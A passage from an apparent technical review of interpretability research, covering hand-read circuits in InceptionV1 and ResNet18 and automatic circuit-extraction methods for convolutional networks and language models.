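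*ParaRNN* (2026) builds the division into the network. Its recurrent weight matrix is block-diagonal, so the units form groups with no recurrent connections between them. A full matrix for 200 units has 40,000 weights, but ten groups of 20 need only 4,000. Each group is a small recurrent network that receives the same inputs, and the overall hidden state is the sum of their contributions. Since the groups don't interact in the recurrent update, no one has to decide how to credit interactions between them there. Words can still interact within each group, so the problem of explaining how the network combines them is smaller but not solved.

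## How convolutional weights build complex features from simple ones

Contextual decomposition explains one prediction at a time. A network's weights are the same for every input, so an explanation of what they compute could apply to all images. The Circuits researchers looked for such explanations in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues write in *Zoom In* that they expected a mess, but individual weights became meaningful once they knew which features the weights connected.

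### Reading a kernel

To read a circuit, a researcher picks a unit, such as a curve detector in the module mixed3b, and finds the channels in the previous layer with the largest weights to it. The researcher then works out what those channels respond to. *Visualizing Weights* recommends labelling each one with its feature visualisation. Finally, the researcher displays the kernel between each channel and the chosen unit as a grid, in which positive weights excite the unit and negative weights inhibit it.

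Suppose that an early detector responds to small arches and that a later unit reads its output through this 3×3 kernel:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 & 2 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The three positive weights form an arch. If the early detector has an activity of 1 at those three positions and 0 elsewhere, the weighted sum is 6. If it is active only across the middle row, the sum is 3, and if it is active everywhere, as on a texture of tiny arches, the sum is 0. The later unit therefore responds best to a large arch made of small ones.

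The kernels between InceptionV1's early curve detectors and its mixed3b curve detectors look much like this, although they are 5×5 and their negative weights are smaller. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve of that orientation, with small negative or zero weights around it. When they have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. When the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the curve that better matches the early detector.

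Researchers can also visualise the weighted combination of all input channels at a single position in the kernel. For a car detector, this shows windows at the top of the kernel and wheels at the bottom.

A unit's weights may reveal a second way to activate it that happens to be missing from a collection of highly activating photographs. Olah and colleagues found no sign of one in the curve detectors' weights, but they could not explain many of the smaller weights.

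### From edges to circles

InceptionV1 builds its main curve detectors from pixels over five layers. Many units in the first layer, conv2d0, are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. The second layer, conv2d1, combines filters for the same edge with opposite contrast, so its units respond whichever side is dark. The third, conv2d2, combines rows of edges into lines, and short edges at changing angles into tiny curves. The module mixed3a assembles these into early curve detectors, and mixed3b combines early curves and lines into ten detectors for curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. At each of the later steps, the positive weights follow the outline of the new shape and connect to earlier detectors that match its direction at each point.

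Networks also combine curve detectors into circle detectors. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show a circle detector with positive weights from each curve detector where its curve would lie on a circle. For example, an arch excites the circle detector at the top, and an upside-down arch excites it at the bottom. Swapping these positions gives what they call an evolute detector, which detects curves that face away from the centre.

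The network repeats this construction at several sizes. Tiny curve detectors in conv2d2 form a small circle detector in mixed3a, early curve detectors in mixed3a form a medium evolute detector in mixed3b, and the curve detectors in mixed3b form large circle and evolute detectors in mixed4a.

### High-low frequency detectors

Curves are an obvious thing for an image classifier to detect, so researchers may be able to read only the circuits they already expect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes a family of detectors that nobody had predicted. Fifteen of the 256 channels in mixed3a respond to fine texture on one side and smooth or blurry texture on the other. This pattern often marks the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background.

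The weights show how the network builds them. Most of the strong inputs to unit 110 of mixed3a either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the opposite. The other detectors in the family have the same two groups of inputs, in different spatial arrangements. Schubert and colleagues checked this by approximating the weights as a sum of two products:

$$W_c(p) \approx u_c\, s_H(p) + v_c\, s_L(p)$$

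Here $W_c(p)$ is the weight from input channel $c$ at position $p$. The nonnegative numbers $u_c$ and $v_c$ give the channel's share in each group and are the same for the whole family. The spatial patterns $s_H$ and $s_L$ can be positive or negative and differ from detector to detector. In practice $s_L$ is close to $-s_H$, so wherever one group excites a detector, the other inhibits it.

When Schubert and colleagues tested the two groups on artificial textures, one responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of the texture's orientation. The orientation of a high-low frequency detector must therefore come mainly from the spatial arrangement of its inputs. At least one input, unit 181 of conv2d2, is odd because it already detects a contrast between textures but contributes to a high-low frequency detector as if it were a high-frequency unit.

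In InceptionV1, a layer of 1×1 filters compresses the channels before the larger filters process them. Schubert and colleagues found similar groups in networks without this compression, so the neat split into two groups probably doesn't depend on it. They also found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers.

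### When opposite cases merge

The high-low frequency detectors mainly feed boundary detectors. Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the strongest weights from them, eight help to detect boundaries. Unit 345, which detects vertical boundaries, responds whether the fine texture is on the left or on the right. If $l$ and $r$ are the amounts of fine texture on the two sides, a simplified version of its computation is

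$$\mathrm{ReLU}(l - r) + \mathrm{ReLU}(r - l) = |l - r|$$

This is exclusive OR: the output is 1 when only one side has fine texture and 0 when both or neither do.

The example also shows a weakness in the shortcut of multiplying successive layers' weights together and ignoring the ReLU between them. Here the product is $(l - r) + (r - l) = 0$, as if texture had no effect on the boundary detector. *Visualizing Weights* reports this cancellation for the real unit 345. Its product weights from unit 89 of conv2d2 are close to zero, even though unit 89 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed into unit 345.

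A circuit for dog heads in InceptionV1 merges opposite cases in a similar way. Over three layers, separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other. Units in the next layer respond to heads facing either way. *Zoom In* calls this pattern "unioning over cases" and notes that the mutual inhibition makes it partly an exclusive OR. The formula above describes an idealised version of this circuit if $l$ and $r$ now stand for evidence of a left-facing and a right-facing head.

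A simpler network that detected a dog's head in any pose by adding up evidence for eyes, fur and a snout, wherever they were, would also respond to a jumble of these parts. In the idealised circuit, the evidence from a jumble cancels out if it supports left- and right-facing heads equally. The positions of the weights also favour proper heads. Units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side, and the units that merge the two directions respond to left- and right-facing heads over regions that extend in different directions from the centre, so the snouts meet at the same point. The real circuit is less strict, because some information about eyes, fur and snouts reaches the later head detectors without going through the left- or right-facing pathway.

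There is some causal evidence for these pathways. In his 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. If the proposed circuit is correct, the removal should do much less harm for animals facing left. Confirming this would help rule out general damage to the network.

### Equivariant circuits

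Families such as the curve detectors make the weights easier to explain, because their members do the same thing in different orientations. Rotating an image around a point changes which curve detector responds there, but the pattern of activity is otherwise nearly the same. Mathematicians call a function $f$ equivariant if transforming its input has the same result as transforming its output in a matching way:

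$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

For the curve detectors, $g$ rotates the image $x$ on the left of the equation and rearranges the detectors' activities on the right. Convolution gives a network a similar property for shifts, since shifting the image also shifts each channel's activity. But InceptionV1's architecture doesn't require rotated copies of a detector, so the network learned them from the training images. It also learned copies that differ in size or colour, or are flipped left to right.

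If two layers contain such families, one would expect their weights to have the same symmetry. For a transformation $T$ and two units $a$ and $b$ in adjacent layers, the rule is

$$W(a \to b) = W(T(a) \to T(b))$$

In words, the connection between two units depends only on how they relate to each other. When $T$ is a rotation, the kernel has to rotate too. If $K$ is the kernel from an early "up" detector (for arches) to a later "up" detector, then the kernel from the early "right" detector to the later "right" detector is $K$ turned 90 degrees clockwise:

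$$K_{\text{right}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its positive weights now form a curve that bulges to the right.

Olah and colleagues illustrate the rule with four curve detectors 90 degrees apart. Each excites the detector with the same orientation in the next layer and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. To see the effect, one can reduce each kernel to a single number for its net effect on a well-placed curve, such as 1 for the same orientation, −1 for the opposite one and, for simplicity, 0 for a quarter turn:

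| Later detector | Early up | Early right | Early down | Early left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Down | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The early curve detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way. Suppose an arch produces the early activities (1, 0, 0.3, 0), in the order of the columns. The weighted sums are then (0.7, 0, −0.7, 0), which ReLU turns into (0.7, 0, 0, 0). Without the negative weights, the later "down" detector would have an activity of 0.3 instead of 0. The negative weights may therefore be why the curve detectors in mixed3b lack the weak response to opposite curves. Rotating the arch by 90 degrees changes the early activities to (0, 1, 0, 0.3) and the later ones to (0, 0.7, 0, 0), so the result rotates with the image.

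The rule leaves far fewer weights to explain. Sixteen kernels connect four early detectors to four later ones, but only four of those kernels are different, one for each relative rotation (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees). With 5×5 kernels, that is 100 distinct weights instead of 400. For two families of ten detectors, the rule would reduce 100 kernels to ten.

Other circuits are special cases in which one unit does not change under the transformation. The high-frequency group looks the same when rotated, so $T(a) = a$, and rotating only the spatial pattern of its weights gives the whole family of high-low frequency detectors. A circle detector is also unchanged by rotation, so $T(b) = b$, and each curve detector connects to it through a rotated copy of one kernel. The circle detector's total input therefore stays the same as the image turns. The rule also applies to colour. Some units excite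 a later unit of the same hue, inhibit one with a slightly different hue and have almost no effect on one with a very different hue.

Real weights follow the rule only approximately. Some families have gaps, and some members have slightly different connections from the rest. A square grid also can rotate exactly only by multiples of 90 degrees. Ten evenly spaced curve detectors would be 36 degrees apart, so no two would be exactly at right angles.

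### Two tests of the account

Researchers who understand how curve detectors work should be able to build them. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a network whose weights one of them set by hand, without copying the learned values. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. The program followed the steps found in InceptionV1, from Gabor filters through lines and early curves to curve detectors, with rotated copies at each step. The handmade detectors responded to artificial curves of many radii and orientations approximately as the learned ones did.

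Building curve detectors by hand is a demanding test of the account, since the learned circuit has around 50,000 parameters and a wrong account of the main steps would probably not produce working detectors. The handmade detectors show that these steps are sufficient to detect curves, and the learned weights give separate evidence that InceptionV1 uses them. However, the handmade detectors were less reliable than the learned ones when colour and texture changed, so the account explains the geometry of curve detection better than it explains what makes the learned detectors reliable on photographs. Replacing InceptionV1's learned detectors with the handmade ones and measuring the loss in classification accuracy would test how much the missing parts matter.

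In the other test, Olah and colleagues built rotation into the architecture of a network loosely based on InceptionV1. Half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to be unaffected by rotation. After training, the rotated half of the layer corresponding to mixed3b included detectors for curves, boundaries, fur parting in a particular direction, and sharp curves that stick out. All have counterparts among InceptionV1's rotated families.

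The architecture forced the network to have rotated copies, so the only evidence is which features took up the rotated half. Those features could have been quite different if InceptionV1's families were just a convenient way for researchers to sort its units. However, Olah and colleagues matched the families by looking at visualisations, and the network's test accuracy was very poor because they had not tuned it. The result supports their catalogue of features more than it supports any particular circuit, since they compared the features and not the weights between them.

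### Scale invariance in ResNet18

InceptionV1 detects small and large copies of a feature mostly in different layers, and so cannot easily merge them in one step. A residual network can, because each block adds its input to its output. In ResNet18, the smallest of the standard residual networks, the sum for channel $c$ is

$$y_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_c + F_c(x)\big)$$

*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) proposes that in some channels $x_c$ responds to a small version of a feature and $F_c$ to a larger version. This is plausible because $F_c$ comes after more convolutions and so usually draws on a larger area of the image. If $x_c$ is 1 for small spots and 0 for large ones, and $F_c$ is the reverse, then $y_c$ is 1 for either. Such a channel is scale-invariant, at least for those two sizes. Unlike the dog-head circuit, it only needs to add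 the two responses and requires no interaction between the two cases.

Adding $x_c$ and $F_c$ does not always preserve both features. If $F_c$ were −0.8 for small spots, the sum would fall to 0.2 and the channel would respond only weakly to them. An earlier study, *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024), compared how strongly $y_c$ responds to the preferred images of $x_c$ and of $F_c$. Some channels mostly passed on the input's feature, some mostly replaced it, and others mixed it with the feature from $F_c$. In the blocks where many channels passed on the input's feature, those channels tended to have smaller weights inside the block, so the block added little to them.

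The 2025 study searches for scale-invariant channels with two tests. Let $v_x$ and $v_F$ be feature visualisations for $x_c$ and $F_c$, and let $S$ double the size of the middle of an image and crop away the rest. A channel passes if

$$F_c(S(v_x)) > \mathrm{ReLU}(F_c(v_x)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac23 < \frac{y_c(v_x)}{y_c(v_F)} < \frac32$$

The left inequality requires $F_c$ to respond more when the input's preferred image is enlarged. The right one requires the channel's final output to be similar for both preferred images. In two of the middle blocks, 18 per cent of channels passed (23 of 128 in block 2.1 and 46 of 256 in block 3.1). In the other blocks that Longon examined, only eight channels passed in total. The visualisations for some of the channels that passed are convincing, and show small and large versions of spots, cylinders or a complex curve.

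A channel can pass these tests with any increase in $F_c$, however slight, so one that adds two unrelated features could pass by luck. Applying the tests to mismatched pairs, with $x_c$ from one channel and $F_c$ from another, would show how often this happens. The tests also rely on visualisations, and Geirhos and colleagues found that InceptionV1 processes these differently from photographs through most of its layers. The 2024 study included a further test, whether shrinking the larger feature made $x_c$ respond more, and Longon still warned of false positives.

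Longon then tested whether the scale-invariant channels help ResNet18 recognise enlarged objects. Longon ablated all of these channels in a block by fixing them at their average activity, then measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs enlarged by cropping away between 10 and 50 per cent of their width and height. Longon did the same with ten random sets of other channels, and divided the accuracy after ablating the scale-invariant channels by the accuracy after ablating a random set. As an invented example, if both ablations left 60 per cent accuracy on normal photographs, but accuracy on enlarged ones was 40 per cent after ablating the scale-invariant channels and 42 per cent after ablating a random set, the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.95. In the experiment, the ratio was lower at every enlargement than on normal photographs, in both blocks, though the differences were small.

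Scale-invariant channels might be more useful in general. To allow for this, Longon kept only random sets that did at least as much damage on normal photographs as the scale-invariant channels did. In block 3.1, where such sets were rare, Longon also accepted sets that left accuracy up to 1 per cent higher. This selection could produce some of the effect by itself, because sets chosen for doing unusual damage on normal photographs will tend to do less unusual damage under any other condition. Accuracy on enlarged photographs would then be relatively high with these sets, which would lower the ratio even if scale invariance played no part.

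The ablation also removes all of $y_c$, so it cannot show that adding a small and a large copy matters. A more direct experiment would hold only $x_c$ or only $F_c$ constant in the sum. If Longon is right, removing $F_c$'s contribution should mainly harm recognition of larger objects, and removing $x_c$'s should mainly harm recognition of smaller ones. For now, the mechanism is a reasonable hypothesis with some suggestive examples, but the evidence that ResNet18 depends on it is weak.

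### How much of InceptionV1 has an explanation

The examples of circuits in InceptionV1 are not a random sample, so they show that readable circuits exist but not how common they are. Olah and colleagues say they chose the four curve detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, and the hue detectors for their simple connections. Other colour units respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights.

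Olah estimates in his slides that the researchers understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. These are units whose behaviour they could describe; far fewer have a detailed explanation in terms of weights. The most thorough such explanation is of the curve circuit, which ends in ten of mixed3b's 480 channels. Olah also writes in the slides that nobody fully understands any non-trivial neural network.

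The explanation of even a well-studied unit leaves out many small weights. Together they could matter, since a hundred weights of 0.02 can have as much effect as a single weight of 2. *Visualizing Weights* notes that nobody knows how much they contribute to the computation.

Polysemantic units make the weights harder to interpret. If two connected units each respond to five features, the one weight between them covers 25 possible connections between features. InceptionV1 has a clear car detector in mixed4c, but its next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. A weight from one of those units could relate to dogs, cars or both. Sparse autoencoders may help by separating the features, as they did for the extra curve detectors that Gorton found.

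Yet even a perfect list of features would not make every weight meaningful. In the earlier example of three features stored in two units, each feature has an effective weight of 1 to its own reading and −0.5 to each of the others. A researcher could mistake the −0.5 weights for useful inhibition, like that between opposite curves, when they are only a side effect of the overlap.

In the informal, preliminary note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these side effects interference weights. In their more realistic toy networks, interference weights were often as large as useful ones, so discarding small weights would not remove them. They suspect that interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining whole networks from their weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies the problem in a language model. This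 problem casts less doubt on the curve circuit than on most circuits, because accidental overlaps would be unlikely to produce the same spatial pattern in every orientation.

The Circuits researchers also chose by hand which units and connections to display, which is slow and makes it easy to stop once the picture makes sense. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) instead searches for a circuit automatically by removing parts of the network while trying to preserve a chosen feature.

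## Extracting circuits from convolutional networks automatically

An automatic search for a circuit starts with a target, such as one channel's response or the score for one class, and a set of removable parts, such as kernels or channels. It looks for a small subset of the parts that still produces the target when all the others are set to zero. The researcher no longer picks the connections by eye but still has to decide what counts as success.

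A circuit is faithful if, running alone, it gives the same output as the whole network. Its sparsity is the share of the network's parts that it leaves out, although some studies use the word for the share that remains. Its causal effect is the change in the output when researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the network running. A circuit can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, when both inputs to the OR unit from the table of interactions are 1, either input alone gives the right output, so either is a faithful circuit. But ablating just one of them has no effect, because the other still produces a 1.

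### Pruning for one feature

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, by Chris Hamblin, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez, targets the response of a single channel. If $f(x)$ is that response to image $x$, and $f_C(x)$ is the response when only the kernels in the set $C$ keep their weights, the aim is

$$\min_C \sum_x \big|f(x) - f_C(x)\big| \qquad \text{with at most } \kappa \text{ kernels in } C$$

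The remaining weights must stay as they are, because retraining could create a new way of computing the feature. Engineers who prune a network to make it faster usually do retrain it.

Trying every subset is hopeless, since there are more than $10^{43}$ ways to choose 13 kernels out of 12,864. Hamblin and colleagues instead give each kernel a score and keep the highest:

$$S = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|$$

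Here $a_{h,w}$ is the kernel's own output at one of $H \times W$ positions, before the layer adds it to the outputs of other kernels. The product estimates how much $f$ would change if that output were set to zero. An output of 2 with a derivative of 0.5 contributes 1, while an output of 10 with a derivative of 0.01 contributes 0.1, so the method can still remove a very active kernel.

The estimate is poor when parts can substitute for each other. In the OR unit with both inputs at 1, the derivative with respect to each input is zero, so both inputs score zero and the search may discard them together. A variant that prunes in ten steps and recomputes the scores after each one could avoid this if it removed the inputs in different steps, but in the experiments it did no better than scoring once.

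Hamblin and colleagues tested the scores on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers, and on several other networks. They measured the correlation between a channel's original and pruned responses to 2,000 photographs. Scores based on derivatives worked better than scores based on the size of the weights. In a version of AlexNet fine-tuned to have many near-zero kernels, all 896 channels of the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 when pruned to half of their kernels. With fewer kernels, the correlation varied widely between channels.

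Channel 56 of AlexNet's third layer is an extreme case. It depends on 12,864 kernels, but a circuit of just 13 of them gives responses highly correlated with the channel's own and fits in one diagram. The strongest connections show that the channel mostly detects a magenta dot right of centre, although its feature visualisation suggests something far more complicated.

Few channels can be reduced this far. When Hamblin and colleagues kept 0.1 per cent of the kernels in the fine-tuned network, about the same share as 13 out of 12,864, 81 per cent of the circuits had no connected path from the image to the channel. The correlation also ignores scale, and because they took its absolute value, a circuit that gave the negative of the original response would score 1. A high score means that one could work out the original response from the circuit's, but the next layer might still not be able to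 use the circuit's output in its place.

### Subcircuits

The scores depend on the images, so the same method can search for the kernels behind a channel's response to particular images. Channel 9 of the fifth layer in the fine-tuned AlexNet responds both to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. When Hamblin and colleagues pruned for terriers, the response to metal deteriorated well before the response to terriers did, and the reverse happened when they pruned for metal. If the two kinds of image had some hidden feature in common, a circuit that preserved one response should have preserved the other. The two subcircuits used the same first-layer kernels and diverged after that.

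As a control, they randomly divided the mixed images into two halves and pruned for each half. The resulting subcircuits overlapped heavily, and each preserved the responses the other was pruned for, so using different photographs does not by itself explain the separation. A channel that responds to monkeys' faces and to written text also split into two subcircuits. Both cases fit the idea that a polysemantic unit combines separate computations.

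Pruning also split a circle detector in the fourth layer into separate subcircuits, although the detector has a single meaning. Hamblin and colleagues showed it arcs of different sizes and angles, then pruned the network to keep its response to one arc. The resulting subcircuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that angle, but not to arcs at other angles. Of all the kernels in the subcircuits for two different angles, fewer than 10% were in both. This is consistent with how InceptionV1's circle detectors combine separate curve detectors.

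### Tracing dependence between layers

Pruning needs a target channel. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start from a few example images of a concept instead. For a channel $m$ and a channel $n$ in the next layer, they compute

$$A(m \to n) = \operatorname*{mean}_x \; |a_m|\,\frac{\partial \|a_n\|}{\partial a_m}$$

which is large if $m$ is active on the examples and $n$ is sensitive to it. The algorithm keeps $k$ channels per layer. After a first guess, it sweeps back and forth through the layers, each time choosing the $k$ channels with the highest total attribution to those already chosen in the neighbouring layer, until the choice stops changing. The user sets $k$, which is the same for every layer. Rajaram and colleagues consider this the method's main limitation.

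With 100 photographs of cars and $k = 5$, the method recovered every unit in the car circuit that researchers had identified by hand in InceptionV1: the detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, and the car detector they feed into. It also found other car units. This is only a modest success, because many methods that favour units active on cars would find car units.

In a stronger test, Rajaram and colleagues fine-tuned InceptionV1 to combine known concepts. Each composite image showed two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and each pair had its own class. The researchers looked for a circuit for each single object, then cut it by zeroing its channels in one layer while holding the channels outside the circuit in the next layer at their normal values. This greatly reduced accuracy on the pairs that contained the object. Accuracy fell less when they cut the most active channels,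 and hardly at all when they cut channels with the largest weights. After they cut the sports-car circuit, the network apparently still recognised a loafer but not a sports car, because when shown both it gave roughly equal probability to all the pairs with a loafer.

Rajaram and colleagues also used the method to reduce errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP tends to misjudge the colour of a traffic light when the name of the other colour is written across the picture. The researchers used 50 images to find a circuit for text. Removing it cut 6 per cent of the edges in one layer and raised accuracy on such pictures from 3 to 87 per cent. They tried three layers and a range of circuit sizes, so part of the gain may come from picking a good setting.

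### Circuits for concepts and categories

Both methods so far give one circuit per target, but a photograph of a scoreboard may also contain sky, flags and a clock. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) looks for a separate circuit for each such concept. The method starts from every channel whose response to the photograph is in the top 1 per cent of its responses to all images, and works forwards. It connects a channel to one in the next layer if zeroing the first lowers the second's activity by an unusually large amount and the two share enough of their most activating images. If four of the ten images that most activate the first channel are also among the second's top ten, the overlap is 0.4. The overlap condition removes connections that are strong but hard to interpret.

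Kwon and colleagues ablated all the circuits for an image together and measured the class score, averaged over 100 images.

| Network | Intact | Random channels ablated | Circuits ablated | As many channels outside the circuits ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 6.41 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 6.18 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 12.93 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 12.95 | 15.88 |

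The circuits clearly matter more than other channels. But they start from channels that are unusually active on the image, and zeroing an active channel has a larger effect than zeroing a quiet one. Ablating equally active channels outside the circuits would be a fairer comparison. Kwon and colleagues describe the large drop as faithfulness, but it measures causal effect, since they didn't test whether a circuit could produce the answer alone.

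Their method also discards every connection through which one channel inhibits another. A circuit extracted this way could not show how InceptionV1's curve detectors suppress curves of the opposite orientation. Hamblin and colleagues' score uses absolute values, so it keeps inhibitory connections. With it, they found subcircuits that stop the circle detector from responding to corners.

In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) tested whether a circuit can compute a class's score without the rest of the network. They extracted a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 classes by removing the lowest-scoring weights until accuracy fell below a threshold. To measure accuracy, they replaced the class's normal score with the circuit's, left the scores of the other 999 classes unchanged, and subtracted the rate of false alarms. If the network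 recognised 60 per cent of crocodiles but also answered "crocodile" for 5 per cent of other images, the accuracy would be 55 per cent.

The circuits averaged 47.5 per cent accuracy on new photographs, about 91 per cent of the full network's 52.3 per cent. Andrade and Konkle report an average sparsity of 45.3 per cent. This could be the share removed or the share kept, but either way about half of the network remains, which is far too much to draw in a diagram. The circuits for most pairs of classes were very similar. Recognising a whole category therefore seems to take much more of AlexNet than detecting the simplest features does.

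### Circuits that outperform the network

More recent results show that subtracting false alarms greatly changes what an accuracy figure means. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address a different problem, which is that swapping a few example images can change the circuit an algorithm finds. They run the algorithm on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the channels it selects in over 95 per cent of them. With their standard settings for images, this guarantees with 99.9 per cent confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one example would not change which channels the method certifies.

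In ResNet-101, these circuits kept about a third of the channels and classified 95 per cent of images correctly, compared with 78 per cent for the full network. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the circuits classified 94 per cent correctly and the full network 7 per cent.

The certified circuits give the right answer on many images where the network gives a wrong one. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that certification removes misleading features, but a faithful circuit should make the network's mistakes too. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100 per cent. In the circuit for digital watches, certification dropped channels that respond to hands and wrists. If ResNet-101 uses wrists to recognise watches, an explanation of how it does so should include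 them.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) reports a more extreme case in a small convolutional network whose weights are the average of ten copies, each trained on a different and very uneven mix of images. The combined network never recognised a cat or a deer, yet an automatic search found a circuit of 41 channels that classified every cat correctly and one of 32 channels that did the same for deer. The study concludes that the network still represents these animals but fails to use the representation, and linear probes support this. The cat circuit may show what the network could do, but it cannot explain the full network's behaviour on cat images, because the full network gets them all wrong.

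### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A circuit may match the network on every possible input without reproducing its mechanism. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two inputs and six components. The final output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $v_6$ | Output |
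|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The output always equals $x_2$. Component $v_1$ copies $x_2$, so it reproduces the output alone. Components $v_2$ and $v_4$ together also reproduce it, by a different calculation. $v_4$ records whether the inputs differ, and combining that with $x_1$ recovers $x_2$. Removing any component from either circuit would break it. There are five such circuits, since $v_3$ can replace $v_2$ and $v_5$ can replace $v_4$.

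In the whole network, flipping any one of the six components flips the output. Someone who took $v_1$ to be the mechanism would wrongly predict that flipping $v_4$ has no effect. Intervening on the network can reveal this mistake, but comparing outputs on normal inputs cannot.

The example also shows how a search can stop too early. The circuit of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ is faithful, but removing any one of them makes it unfaithful. An algorithm that removes one part at a time would therefore stop there, even though removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is faithful on its own.

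Nobody can check a circuit on every possible real image. Hadad and colleagues extracted circuits from three small convolutional networks by comparing outputs on sample images. They then checked the circuits on all slightly altered versions of those images, using a program that can prove bounds on a network's outputs. Depending on the network, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits stayed close to the full network's output on all the altered images. When the researchers also used the program during the search, all the resulting circuits stayed close. For one network, this increased the time per circuit from a quarter of a second to about 50 minutes, and the average circuit size from 16 filters to 19.

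### Several circuits for one behaviour

A trained network can also have many faithful circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive OR, then tested all its possible circuits. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

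Language models have too many circuits to test them all. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead searched for one circuit, then for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. They tested this on GPT-2's choice between two names, which Kadu and colleagues also studied. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism among many.

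Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, draw a different conclusion from similar observations. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five language models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Activations from runs on common and rare words were also interchangeable. When the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, their tests did detect the difference.

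The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because two different sets of connections between components can carry the same intermediate results. Low overlap therefore shows that a diagram is not unique, but tests like those of Bayat Makou and colleagues are needed to show that the computation differs. The number of alternative circuits may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models and found alternatives more often when the model was unsure of its answer.

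### Whether convolutional circuits are unique

The basic argument applies to any network with redundant parts, and convolutional networks have some. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) found that in early convolutional layers, channels of the same type share 1.14 to 1.25 times as much information as channels of different types. This overlap might let one channel replace another, but it does not show that one can. Superposition, which Chen and colleagues use to explain why language models have many circuits, probably occurs in convolutional networks too.

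Their other explanation, the huge number of routes through a transformer, applies less well to convolutional networks. Every component of a transformer can take input from all earlier ones. In AlexNet, each layer takes input only from the layer before it, so there are fewer ways to form two circuits for the same channel without overlapping. Residual networks are somewhere in between, because their sums let a signal skip blocks.

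In language models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. This concern applies directly to the image classifier circuits of Anani and colleagues, who kept whole channels and therefore every kernel between two selected channels. Their results are thus weak evidence for any particular set of connections. Hamblin and colleagues removed individual kernels, which is a stricter test.

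No one seems to have repeated Chen and colleagues' search on a convolutional network. The closest evidence comes from the network that could not recognise cats. It recognised 82 per cent of birds, and its bird circuit alone recognised all of them. After the researchers ablated that circuit, the rest of the network still recognised 28 per cent, so it contained at least a partial alternative. The network's unusual training may have made this more likely, and the researchers did not look for a second complete circuit.

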